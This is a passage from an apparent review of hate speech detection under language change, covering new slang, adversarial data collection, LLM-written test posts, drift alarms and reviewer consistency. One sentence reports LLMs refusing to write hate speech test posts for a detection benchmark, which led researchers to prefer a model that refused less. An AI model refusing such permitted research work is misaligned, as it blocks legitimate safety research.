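The second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of new vocabulary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences from Reddit and paired each with a version that replaced an existing word with one coined or given a new sense between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". The replacement was meant to preserve the meaning, so a model that handled the new word correctly should have given both versions the same label. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences by hand, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.67.

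GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo for 14.9% and FLAN-T5-large for 16.0%. Perspective changed only 2.9% and had the best overall F1, 0.71. Six of the 20 models changed more than 10% of their labels. A low rate is not always good, because a model that labels everything harmless would have a rate of zero.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not report how often a model changes its label when one ordinary word replaces another, so these figures lack a baseline. The experiment also cannot show how well a model recognises a new slur, because the new words were general vocabulary and only about 6% of the sentences, or about 20 pairs, seem to have been hateful. That estimate is based on the scores of models that labelled every sentence harmless.

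Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether standard hate speech benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test posts, predict how models do in the two experiments. They ranked the models on four benchmarks and compared each ranking with those from the experiments using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15 for the first experiment and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the second. The benchmarks agreed better with one another, with an average correlation of 0.36.

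With so few models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the negative values do not show that models with good benchmark scores cope worse with change. The mismatch may also have little to do with time, because the first experiment used posts about different subjects from a different community, and a model can do badly on those in any year. To separate the effect of time from that of subject and community, the researchers could have scored the models on the same Reddit posts without regard to date and compared those scores with the benchmarks.

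### Ten years of Persian tweets

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) contains 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022. Half of each year's tweets were chosen at random and the other half to cover the full range of scores from an existing detector. Three native speakers labelled every tweet and agreed with a kappa of 0.69. They used the same guidelines throughout, so a change in guidelines cannot explain differences between years.

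The table gives macro-F1 for four setups. The first three use versions of the language model Llama 3: one trained on a separate set of tweets from 2020 to early 2023, one trained on tweets from all ten years, and one trained and tested within a single year. The fourth uses GPT-5, which received instructions but no training examples.

| Test year | Trained on 2020 to 2023 | Trained on all years | Trained on the test year | GPT-5 |
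|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 59.9 |
| 2014 | 57.3 | 66.9 | 45.3 | 56.4 |
| 2015 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 50.6 |
| 2018 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| 2020 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| 2021 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.7 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 79.3 | 90.6 |

Bokaei and colleagues write that the model trained on recent tweets scored above 88 from 2020 to 2022, although their table gives 81.3 for 2020. It scored between 57 and 65 for 2013 to 2015. They attribute the decline to changes in language over time and report that training on all years made performance more stable.

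Training on all years raised scores on tweets from 2013 to 2015 by 6 to 12 points, but the difference between the first and last years only shrank from 30.5 points to 26.3. GPT-5, given no training examples, had a difference of 30.7 points. Models trained and tested on tweets from the same year, with no gap in time, scored 41.4 in 2013 and 79.3 in 2022. Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from the early tweets being harder to classify.

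Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets used a wider range of words and names, which is one possible reason. The proportion of hateful tweets also changed. If their yearly percentages are shares of all the hateful tweets, about 18% of tweets were hateful in the earliest year and 48% in the peak year. A detector that correctly classified 85% of hateful tweets and 85% of non-hateful tweets would have a macro-F1 of about 0.85 in the peak year but only 0.79 in the earliest year.

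Another problem with the test of the model trained on recent tweets is that it measures how well a detector from the 2020s classifies tweets from the 2010s, while a detector in use has to classify posts written after its training. A language model's training data may cover the events of 2013 but cannot cover next year's. The German newspaper study found that accuracy fell little on older text and much more on newer text, so a test on older tweets is a poor guide to accuracy after launch. Training on tweets up to 2017 and testing on each later year would be more useful and would need no new data.

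ParsHate shows why new events matter even when the language stays the same. One tweet mocks "Hassan the key-maker", a reference to the key that former Iranian president Hassan Rouhani used as a campaign symbol. GPT-5 recognised the tweet as hateful, but the two fine-tuned models that Bokaei and colleagues examined missed it. On the 7% of hateful tweets that were implicit, those models had F1 scores of about 4 and 6 out of 100, compared with 84 for explicit hate. They did worst on cultural and historical references, and each new scandal or campaign can add more of these.

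### Slang that newer models know, and slang they cannot know

In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Chinese words that look harmless but have acquired toxic meanings. "Android", for instance, can be an insult for people seen as poor or lacking taste, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. The test contained 490 toxic sentences with such words and 134 harmless ones. Its categories included sexual content and crime as well as hate speech.

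| Detector | Toxic sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 92% |
| Small Qwen model trained to search the web | 93% |

Gemini's overall accuracy was 92.9% on this test and 91.8% on ordinary toxic and harmless text, so new slang did not measurably lower its accuracy. It misclassified only about four of the 134 harmless sentences. This is the strongest result against the claim that new words necessarily make a detector fail. Cui and colleagues attribute newer models' improvement to more recent knowledge, but these models are also more capable in general.

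Cui and colleagues helped the small model keep up in another way, by training it to look up suspicious words. The model has only 7 billion parameters, and its original training text ended in October 2023, but it correctly explained a sarcastic expression that became popular in February 2024. The same model trained without search caught 88% of the toxic sentences, so much of the gain came from the training examples. Search helped most with words that were new to the original model, raising the share caught from 85% to 94%.

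The test favours slang that somebody has already explained, because Cui and colleagues included a word only if its toxic meaning appeared on the first page of search results. Qwen3-Max wrote most of the example sentences, and real posts may offer fewer clues. The work still involved people, as some of the words came from websites where internet users explain new slang, and the researchers and their colleagues checked every entry twice.

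To simulate slang that nobody has explained yet, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, replaced drug slang in tweets with the names of Pokémon characters. They tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things. The models had classified at least 90% of the original tweets correctly. After the replacement, their average precision was 98% and their average recall was 59%.

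The models could often infer what an unknown word meant from the rest of the tweet, but they missed about two in five of the relevant tweets. Some of these may have been impossible for anyone to recognise without knowing the code. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few correct flags can be enough to reveal a new term, which people can then add to a search list. Detecting drug slang also differs from detecting hate speech, because the models only had to recognise a subject, not judge whether a post attacked a group.

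### Telling the causes apart

A score can fall for several reasons, and these need different repairs. The repairs in this table are inferences from the studies, which did not test most of them.

| Cause | Closest attempt to isolate it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new word | Di Bonaventura and colleagues' sentence pairs; Carpenter and colleagues' invented slang | An explanation of the word, or a web search if one exists |
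| A new topic | Jin and colleagues' removal of topic words | New labelled posts, or a model that knows the topic |
| A different share of hate | Jin and colleagues, who held it constant | A new threshold |
| Harder posts | Bokaei and colleagues' training and testing within one year | A better detector, since fresher data may not help |
| Changed rules | The Xiaohongshu experiment, which changed labels but not posts | New labels or an edited policy |

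Old words with new meanings are harder to isolate, because the word itself stays the same. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a test of such words. The researchers selected 19 English words from more than 21,000 candidates. Each of the 19 has both an ordinary and a derogatory sense, as "snowflake" does, and the researchers traced their use in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They hid the words from the LLM that first sorted the definitions, because LLMs tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive.

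Changes in moderation rules can also affect a study's results unnoticed. The German newspaper's moderators made their decisions as the comments arrived, so if the newspaper became stricter about some subjects during the pandemic, the labels would have changed along with the language. Justen and colleagues acknowledge that such a change is possible in principle, but they cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in their data. Having one group label all the posts afterwards, as in ParsHate, avoids this problem, but the annotators may have forgotten what an old post referred to.

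Finally, the detector itself may change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites research in which Perspective's toxicity scores varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models being evaluated. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute this to updates by the provider. An organisation that rents its detector may therefore see a score rise or fall when neither the posts nor its own rules have changed. It can check for this by rerunning the detector on a fixed set of old posts at regular intervals.

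## Annotators who try to fool the model: the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset

A direct way to find a hate speech detector's weaknesses is to pay people to look for them. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write posts that a model would misclassify, retrained the model on those posts, and repeated the process with the new version. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful, which they published as the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset. The model became much harder to fool, but nearly all of the improvement came early.

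### Four rounds in four months

The first model was RoBERTa, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets. Annotators typed entries into a web page and saw immediately whether they had fooled it. From round 2 onwards, half the entries were edited copies of other entries, and annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers.

| Round | What guided the annotators | Entries | Hateful entries misclassified | Harmless entries misclassified | All misclassified |
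|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own ideas | 11,157 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22 known weaknesses of detectors | 9,996 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | Real hateful websites | 9,950 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | Real websites, with one target group each | 10,152 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

These rates measure the model's progress imperfectly. Annotators probably found it harder to fool the model when they got no feedback, which would exaggerate the drop after round 1. But they were also becoming more skilled, which would hide some of the model's improvement.

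The model also went from doing worse on harmless entries in the first two rounds to doing worse on hateful ones in the last two. Open threats fooled it least often (18%). Implicit hostility fooled it 46% of the time, and praise for hateful people, groups or events 55%.

Twenty annotators did the work between September 2020 and January 2021, ten for 12 weeks and ten for only the last four. They had half a day of training, a test assignment, individual sessions and daily meetings, far more than the 90 minutes of training in Myanmar. Eleven had been targets of online abuse, but the team did not check whether their entries differed from the others'.

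Other annotators checked the labels, and experts reviewed 760 to 1,011 disputed entries in each round. Agreement on newly written entries (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, as the hostility became subtler. Some of the entries counted as errors in the last round may therefore be ones that people would also label differently.

### Pairs that differ by a few words

About 15,000 entries are copies of existing entries that an annotator edited just enough to reverse the correct label, for example by adding "not" to a claim that Muslims are a threat to the UK, or by redirecting an insult from black people to the local council. A model that reacts only to the word "Muslims" or "threat" will give both versions of the first example the same label and get one wrong. Training on such pairs pushes the model to use the rest of the sentence.

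In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pairs help. They trained one model only on original entries from this dataset and another on the same amount of data, half of which was edits made by people. The model trained with edits did worse on test entries from the same dataset but better on nearly all the other hate speech datasets.

They also had three programs write the edits. ChatGPT's edits were almost as useful as people's. The two weaker programs often left a hateful post hateful, although the researchers had assumed that every edit reversed the label. The comparison favoured the human edits, because people had already removed the faulty ones from that set. It also dates from 2023, and newer LLMs would probably make fewer such mistakes.

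### Where the improvement came from

Vidgen and colleagues kept a tenth of each round's entries for testing. About half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data, because the team had found that the model did much worse on their entries. The model had partly learned the habits of individual writers, as the AI4Dignity detector seems to have done. The scores below are macro-F1.

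| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The round 4 column is the most informative because none of these models had trained on entries from that round. Adding round 1 to the training data made no difference, adding round 2 raised the score by 14 points, and adding round 3 raised it by about one point, roughly the variation between training runs.

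The team also trained models on single rounds, without the older datasets. On the round 4 test, the model trained on round 1 scored 52.4, compared with 74.9 for round 2, 73.2 for round 3 and 69.6 for round 4. So about 8,000 training entries from round 2 did as well as a training set that also included nearly half a million older posts. Any one of the last three rounds provided most of the benefit, which suggests that their shared features, such as the paired edits, mattered more than repeating the process. The small model may also have reached its limit, or the disputed labels may have kept scores down.

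A German-language project found that variety mattered more than quantity. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) also describes four rounds, but with a different method in each. Annotators first wrote their own entries, then checked translations of entries from the English dataset, then checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged, and finally edited difficult entries to reverse their labels. Adding 800 entries from any one round to the older training data raised accuracy on a separate test by at most 2.8 points. A mixture of 800 entries from all four rounds raised it by 9.8 points, and all 7,701 training entries raised it by 12.2.

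### A fixed test, and what it missed

That separate test was the German version of HateCheck, a set of short posts that test specific abilities. For the English original, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 posts covering 18 kinds of hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that resembles it. (*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages.)

To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most had been targets of it themselves. Several complained that moderation systems penalise counter-speech, in which people quote or refer to hate speech to object to it. This is a convincing use of context experts because it relied on the failures they had seen and did not depend on their labels being better than anyone else's.

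The complaint was justified. In 2020 Google's Perspective caught every direct threat in the test but correctly classified only 16% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. It also flagged nearly all sentences that rejected a hateful idea, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die.

Vidgen and colleagues' first model classified 60% of the HateCheck posts correctly, Perspective 77%, and the model trained on the first three rounds 95%. But the test was not fully independent of the training. The guidance for round 2 covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, several researchers worked on both projects, and 21 entries in the dataset were practically identical to HateCheck posts. Most HateCheck posts also come from templates in which only the name of the group changes. After round 2, the team banned annotators from using templates because models learn them too easily.

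The model that scored 95% on HateCheck still failed on 28% of the entries that annotators wrote to fool it in round 4. This is the study's best evidence for continued human testing, since a fixed test can reveal only the weaknesses its makers thought of. Another human effort, *Hatemoji* (2021), soon showed that both commercial and academic models clearly failed on hate expressed with emoji. Training on entries collected in the same adversarial way reduced these failures.

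### Invented posts and real ones

None of this shows how well the model would work on a platform. Annotators invented the entries, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that this kind of training can produce unrealistic data. (By contrast, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested detectors on representative samples of tweets.)

Hate is also far rarer on a platform than in the dataset. The model that scored 95% overall on HateCheck correctly labelled 95% of the hateful posts and 93% of the harmless ones. At those rates, about 94% of its flags would be correct if 54% of posts were hateful, as in the dataset, but only about 12% if 1% were. Goldzycher and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran a detector on a million sentences from German newspapers and it flagged 8,056. People checked 3,227 of these, starting with those with the highest confidence scores,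 and found that only 48 were hateful.

The rounds do not represent change over time either. They took less than four months in total, and they differed mainly in what the researchers told the annotators to do. (Researchers have nevertheless used them to test automatic drift alarms.)

### When LLMs write the difficult cases

Writing entries by hand is slow, and people run out of ideas. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new posts for 24 of the HateCheck categories and a second model to filter out unsuitable ones. HateBERT, an older detector, did worse on the LLM's posts than on the human-written ones in 10 of the 13 hateful categories, mostly because the LLM wrote prejudice without slurs or swearing. But it did worse on the human-written posts in 7 of the 11 harmless categories, so the two sources exposed different weaknesses. The LLM also struggled to write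 convincing examples of people reclaiming a slur.

LLM-written tests still need checking, especially in less common languages. In *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese judged 72% of a sample of LLM-written posts to be high quality, compared with 83% of posts made from templates that people had translated or edited. Many of the LLM's posts did not test what they were supposed to; in Indonesian, they averaged 0.47 out of 1 for matching the intended category. The researchers used a small regional model, partly because it refused fewer requests. A stronger LLM might do better if it did not refuse to write such posts.

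The largest recent attempt, *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used no human writers. Eight LLMs wrote as 2,285 imagined speakers about 34 groups, producing 791,283 texts. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six automatic judges voted that it was. Generating the texts took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of processor time, not counting the judging. Vidgen and colleagues had paid their annotators £16 an hour for up to 12 weeks.

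Zhang and colleagues then took the model from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds and trained it further on a balanced selection of 67,452 of these texts. Its average F1 on four outside benchmarks rose from about 75 to 78. A newer type of model trained only on the LLM-written texts reached about 77.5, so the human entries no longer gave a clear advantage on these benchmarks. The benchmarks were not entirely independent, though, because one consists of LLM-written text and the researchers used human labels from another to choose the four-vote rule.

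Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, got much worse results with synthetic data. They trained models to rewrite toxic text politely, and the models trained on LLM-written insults scored up to 30% lower than those trained on human-written ones. The LLMs kept using the same few insults. Zhang and colleagues used many speakers and several LLMs to avoid this problem, but the two studies also trained models for different tasks.

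### What newer models still get wrong

LLMs now classify most of the original HateCheck correctly. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that three smaller, older LLMs misclassified between 77% and 94% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four Chinese LLMs suited to large-scale labelling (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). All four scored between 95% and 97% on HateCheck overall, based on the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and on harmless ones. MiniMax M3.1 Flash still misclassified 27 (16%) of the 173 posts that quoted hate to challenge it. Because HateCheck has been public since 2020, some of it may have been in the models' training data, a concern that Sen and colleagues raised about ChatGPT.

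The high averages hid a weakness in detecting hate against women. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described the sentences about women as personal dislike of an individual, although the models recognised an attack on a group when the sentence was about trans people. Giving them a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Röttger and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2020 models. Wang and Song found it in 2026 without new annotation, by comparing the models' answers to sentences people had written six years earlier.

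Other remaining errors depend on how people define hate speech. All four LLMs misclassified the same 26 HateCheck posts, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected. The models labeled this abuse as hate speech, although HateCheck's definition excludes it.

Zhang and colleagues' human check supports the same conclusion. Three people labelled each of 400 LLM-written texts. The automatic judges gave the same answer 98% of the time on the 281 texts where all three people agreed, but matched the majority only about 61% of the time on the other 119.

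None of these studies had people and an LLM compete to fool the same current detector. In the closest one, Goldzycher and colleagues tested GPT-4 on entries that people had written or selected to fool a much smaller model, and GPT-4 scored 81% to 83%. All five LLMs in the test misclassified the same 30 entries, with and without examples in the prompt. All 30 were harmless, and many were counter-speech or reports of hate crimes.

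## Automatic drift alarms, and reviewers who drift too

In the projects described so far, people found a detector's weaknesses by reading new posts or writing difficult ones. Software could take over part of this work by comparing new posts with old ones and raising an alarm when something changes. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on toxic comments, a broader category than hate speech. When the test moved from older to newer comments, only the monitors that relied on existing labels raised an alarm. Reviewers' own judgments also change, so labels are not a fixed standard.

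### Why a text alarm can be wrong

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts a week. In April, 100 of them are about football, and in June, during a tournament, 600 are. The detector is right about 90% of the football posts and 90% of the others, so its accuracy is the same in both months. The Jensen–Shannon distance, a common way to compare two distributions, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Between the April and June topic mixes it is about 0.46, so an alarm set to 0.30 would go off even though the detector had not become less accurate.

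Now suppose that 50 posts a week contain the phrase "our guests". In April all 50 are harmless. By June, hostile users are using the phrase to sneer at refugees, and 40 of the 50 are hateful. If the posts still contain the same words overall, the distance is 0 and no alarm goes off. The detector has learned that the phrase is harmless, so it misses all 40. It still catches 45 of the 50 other hateful posts, as it did in April, but it now catches only 45 of 90 hateful posts in total, so its recall has dropped from 90% to 50%.

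*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated a change in the correct answers alone, and none of its label-free measures moved. In practice, a new insult often appears alongside other new words, which a text alarm can detect. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free alarms depend on the inputs and the correct answers changing together. Alarms that track the error rate avoid this problem, but they need labels for at least some new posts.

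False alarms are especially common when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records, drawing every batch from the same data so that there was no real drift. The population stability index, a measure widely used in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on none with batches of 300. Another standard measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. Text may behave differently from income records, but a small group that collects a few dozen posts a day should test its alarm on unchanged data first.

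### DriftGuard's five monitors

DriftGuard compares a batch of new posts with a reference batch that represents the detector's original data. It has five monitors:

- **Overall text** is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the short character sequences in the two batches.
- **Identity-related harm** covers the change in the share of posts labelled as attacks on someone's identity, and the change in the average score for such attacks.
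- **Model uncertainty** is the change in average entropy, which is 0 for a post the detector is certain about and 1 for a post it gives a 50% chance of being toxic.
- **Toxicity risk** covers the change in the average toxicity score and in the share of posts the detector flags.
- **Missed hate** is the change in the share of all posts that are toxic but not flagged.

The system updates the detector if any of these seven measures passes its threshold, such as 0.30 for text distance or half a percentage point for missed hate.

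Xin and colleagues tried two kinds of change. In the first, they trained a small language model on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news websites, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on toxic comments released by Jigsaw, a Google unit, and tested it on DynaHate, the entries that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote to fool a model.

| Measure | Needs labels for new posts | Civil Comments | Jigsaw to DynaHate |
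|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity attacks | Yes | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Average identity-attack score | Yes | +0.031 (alarm) | Not available |
| Average uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share of posts flagged | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share of posts toxic but missed | Yes | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

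Xin and colleagues conclude that a single measure of overall text is not enough, and the table supports this, because that measure stayed below its threshold in both tests. But on Civil Comments, all four measures that work without labels missed the change. They had little to detect, because Xin and colleagues seem to have sampled about equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from each year, which would hide a rise in toxicity. Three of the four raised an alarm on DynaHate, where the data switched from ordinary comments to entries designed to confuse a detector. That is a much bigger change than most platforms would see from one month to the next.

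Letting any measure trigger an update also raises the overall rate of false alarms. If each of the seven measures had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each batch, the system would raise one in about 7% of batches, or roughly twice in 30 days of daily checks. Xin and colleagues report no test on a batch without drift.

The 7% threshold for missed hate is particularly sensitive. In the original data, the toxic comments that the Civil Comments detector missed made up about 6.5% of all comments. In a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, that share would exceed 7% by chance about a quarter of the time. A platform that used this threshold would need many more labels per batch or would have to accept frequent unnecessary updates.

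### Where the update labels come from

After an alarm, DriftGuard trains the detector on 800 recent posts, which Xin and colleagues call a "hard mix":

1. 280 are toxic posts that the detector gave low toxicity scores.
2. 200 are toxic posts involving identity that it is likely to miss.
3. 200 are harmless posts that it gave high toxicity scores.
4. 120 are the posts it is least certain about.

If one group has too few posts, the system fills the gap with other high-ranking posts. This happened on DynaHate, which lacks the identity scores the second group needs. The update takes little compute because it leaves most of the detector's weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

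Only the last group can be chosen without labels. Finding toxic posts with low scores requires knowing which posts are toxic, so every candidate must be labeled before selection. Active learning needs fewer labels because it selects posts before they are labeled. For DynaHate, Xin and colleagues used a pool of 3,000 posts, half to set the detector's threshold and half as candidates for the 800. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had already labeled these posts in 2020 and 2021. A platform repeating the procedure on new posts would need about 3,000 new labels for each update.

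Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could instead use delayed reviews, disagreements between models or lists of high-risk words, but they did not test any of these.

### What the update achieved

The last column in this table is an estimate based on the published recall, accuracy and share of missed toxic posts.

| Test and update | Recall on toxic posts | Accuracy | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
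|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, no update | 84.5% | 81.5% | about 22% |
| Civil Comments, random update | 85.0% | 82.4% | unclear |
| Civil Comments, hard mix | 87.8% | 83.3% | about 21% |
| DynaHate, no update | 71.1% | 55.7% | about 63% |
| DynaHate, random update | 81.7% | 58.6% | unclear |
| DynaHate, hard mix | 85.2% | 60.1% | about 71% |

On Civil Comments, the hard mix raised recall by three points without more false alarms, a small but useful gain. On DynaHate, recall rose by 14 points, but the overall result was much weaker. The updated detector wrongly flagged about seven in ten harmless posts, and its accuracy of 60% was only five points better than flagging everything. Macro-F1 rose by just 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +1.1).

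A change of threshold may explain much of the higher recall. Xin and colleagues aimed for 85% recall. They set the updated detectors' thresholds on labelled posts from the new data, but left the old detector's threshold as set on the old data. They could have checked how much the training itself added by setting the old detector's threshold on the new data too.

The random update used 800 recent posts, half toxic and half harmless. It had lower recall than the hard mix on both tests, but its published figures are inconsistent, so it is hard to tell how much better the hard mix was. On DynaHate, its figures imply that 43% of the test posts were toxic, while those for the other two detectors imply 55%, although all three were supposed to be tested on the same posts.

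### HateGuard: new words in a prompt

Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, updated an LLM's prompt instead of retraining a detector. Their system, HateGuard, is meant for sudden waves of hate that follow events such as a pandemic or a war. It works in four steps:

1. Human moderators find a few posts from the new wave.
2. A program extracts new targets and insults from them, such as "antimaskers" and "maskhole".
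3. The system inserts these words into a prompt template.
4. GPT-4 answers a series of questions about each post, including whether it mentions a target, whether it contains an insult, whether the insult is aimed at the target and whether it incites hate. It then decides whether the post is hateful.

The system also extracts words from the posts it flags. Starting with ten tweets about masks, it found three new targets and terms, and by the end of the wave's early phase it had 39. Because the list grows from the system's own flags, it could also pick up the system's mistakes.

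Vishwamitra and colleagues tested HateGuard on 4,000 tweets about COVID-19, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the first quarters of the years they studied, HateGuard caught 94% of hateful tweets, compared with 34% for an existing BERT classifier. After the researchers retrained the BERT classifier on labelled tweets from the earlier quarters, it caught 80% in the last quarter, while HateGuard caught 92%. The new labels clearly helped the BERT classifier, though it may have learned the researchers' definition of hate as well as the new vocabulary.

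It is less clear whether the new words helped GPT-4. With a general prompt, without the new words or the series of questions, GPT-4 caught 80% to 96% of hateful tweets, depending on the subject, but only 69% to 82% of its flags were correct. With HateGuard, at least 92% were correct. The researchers did not test the questions without the new words, so either could have produced the improvement. GPT-4 also came out after all three waves, so its training data may have included words like "maskhole".

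People still did a good deal of the work. The researchers wrote the prompts and labelling rules by hand, and decided to count people who refused masks or vaccines as possible targets. Crowd workers labelled the test tweets, and two experts checked them. The system needed only 10 to 20 example tweets per quarter, but the researchers already knew that the waves had happened and took these examples from tweets they had collected by searching for hashtags linked to each wave. On a live platform, somebody or something has to detect a new wave before HateGuard can respond to it. Vishwamitra and colleagues warn that HateGuard could misclassify harmless posts if nobody supervises or reviews its decisions.

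### The same person, two weeks later

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators agree with themselves over time, whereas most researchers who measure agreement compare different annotators. They had 16 US crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four language tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later. On the offensive language task, the workers gave the same answer both times for 74% of the texts, only slightly more than the 68% agreement between different workers. A separate hate speech study by Abercrombie and other colleagues had found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%.

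These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary posts, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which the original annotators had disagreed. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were so few workers.

Workers can label inconsistently without their standards drifting. Suppose each worker has a usual answer for every text but gives the other one 15% of the time, through carelessness or doubt. If they label the same text twice, their two answers will match about 74.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), even if their opinions haven't changed. These slips add noise to a detector's training labels but may leave the overall share of posts labelled hateful much the same. Drift would show up as more changes in one direction than the other, for instance if people became used to insults and stopped flagging them.

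Abercrombie and colleagues cite two older studies of other language tasks, which found that self-agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew. This could be because people's opinions gradually changed, or because people remembered their earlier answers when the gap was short. Other evidence is scarce. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language technology research reported self-agreement, and only one of those was about abusive language.

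Drift would be hardest to spot when it affects all the reviewers. If an event such as the #MeToo movement changes how they all see a certain kind of remark, they will still agree with one another, so the usual agreement scores will stay high.

### Deciding when to ask a person

Even if reviewers' accuracy varies, a system can try to use them when they are most reliable. In "learning to defer", a system learns both to classify posts and to choose which ones to send to a person. Ideally, it sends a post when the person is at least as likely as the detector to label it correctly. If the detector is 70% sure of its label and the reviewer is right about such posts 85% of the time, the post goes to the reviewer. If tiredness has reduced the reviewer's accuracy to 65%, the detector should decide.

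Most such systems treat the reviewer's accuracy as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) added a memory of whether the reviewer's recent answers were correct. The researchers tested this on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, which they divided into blocks of ten. The detector alone was about 88% accurate. They simulated all the reviewers, whose accuracy depended only on a tweet's position in its block.

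| Simulated expert | Accuracy over ten tweets | Standard system | System with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 100% to 55% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Warm-up, then fatigue | 85% up to 99%, then down to 60% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Practice | 65% to 94% | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The memory added about one percentage point. A simpler version that knew only the tweet's position, and not whether the expert's recent answers had been correct, achieved about half to nine-tenths of that gain, because the experts followed the same pattern in every block. The researchers chose each pattern so that the expert was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the detector, which is when this method can help. A real moderator is unlikely to go from perfect accuracy to barely better than chance within ten tweets, and Mou and colleagues describe the patterns as stylised test cases.

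The researchers found some real evidence of changing accuracy in other fields. Among 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 simple images, 18 became less accurate by more than ten percentage points in the second half, and nine of those had passed the attention checks. Large drops were rare, but moderation is harder and more distressing, with much longer sessions. When the researchers replayed the answers of three workers chosen for their changing accuracy, the new system beat the standard one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The smallest gain could have been due to chance.

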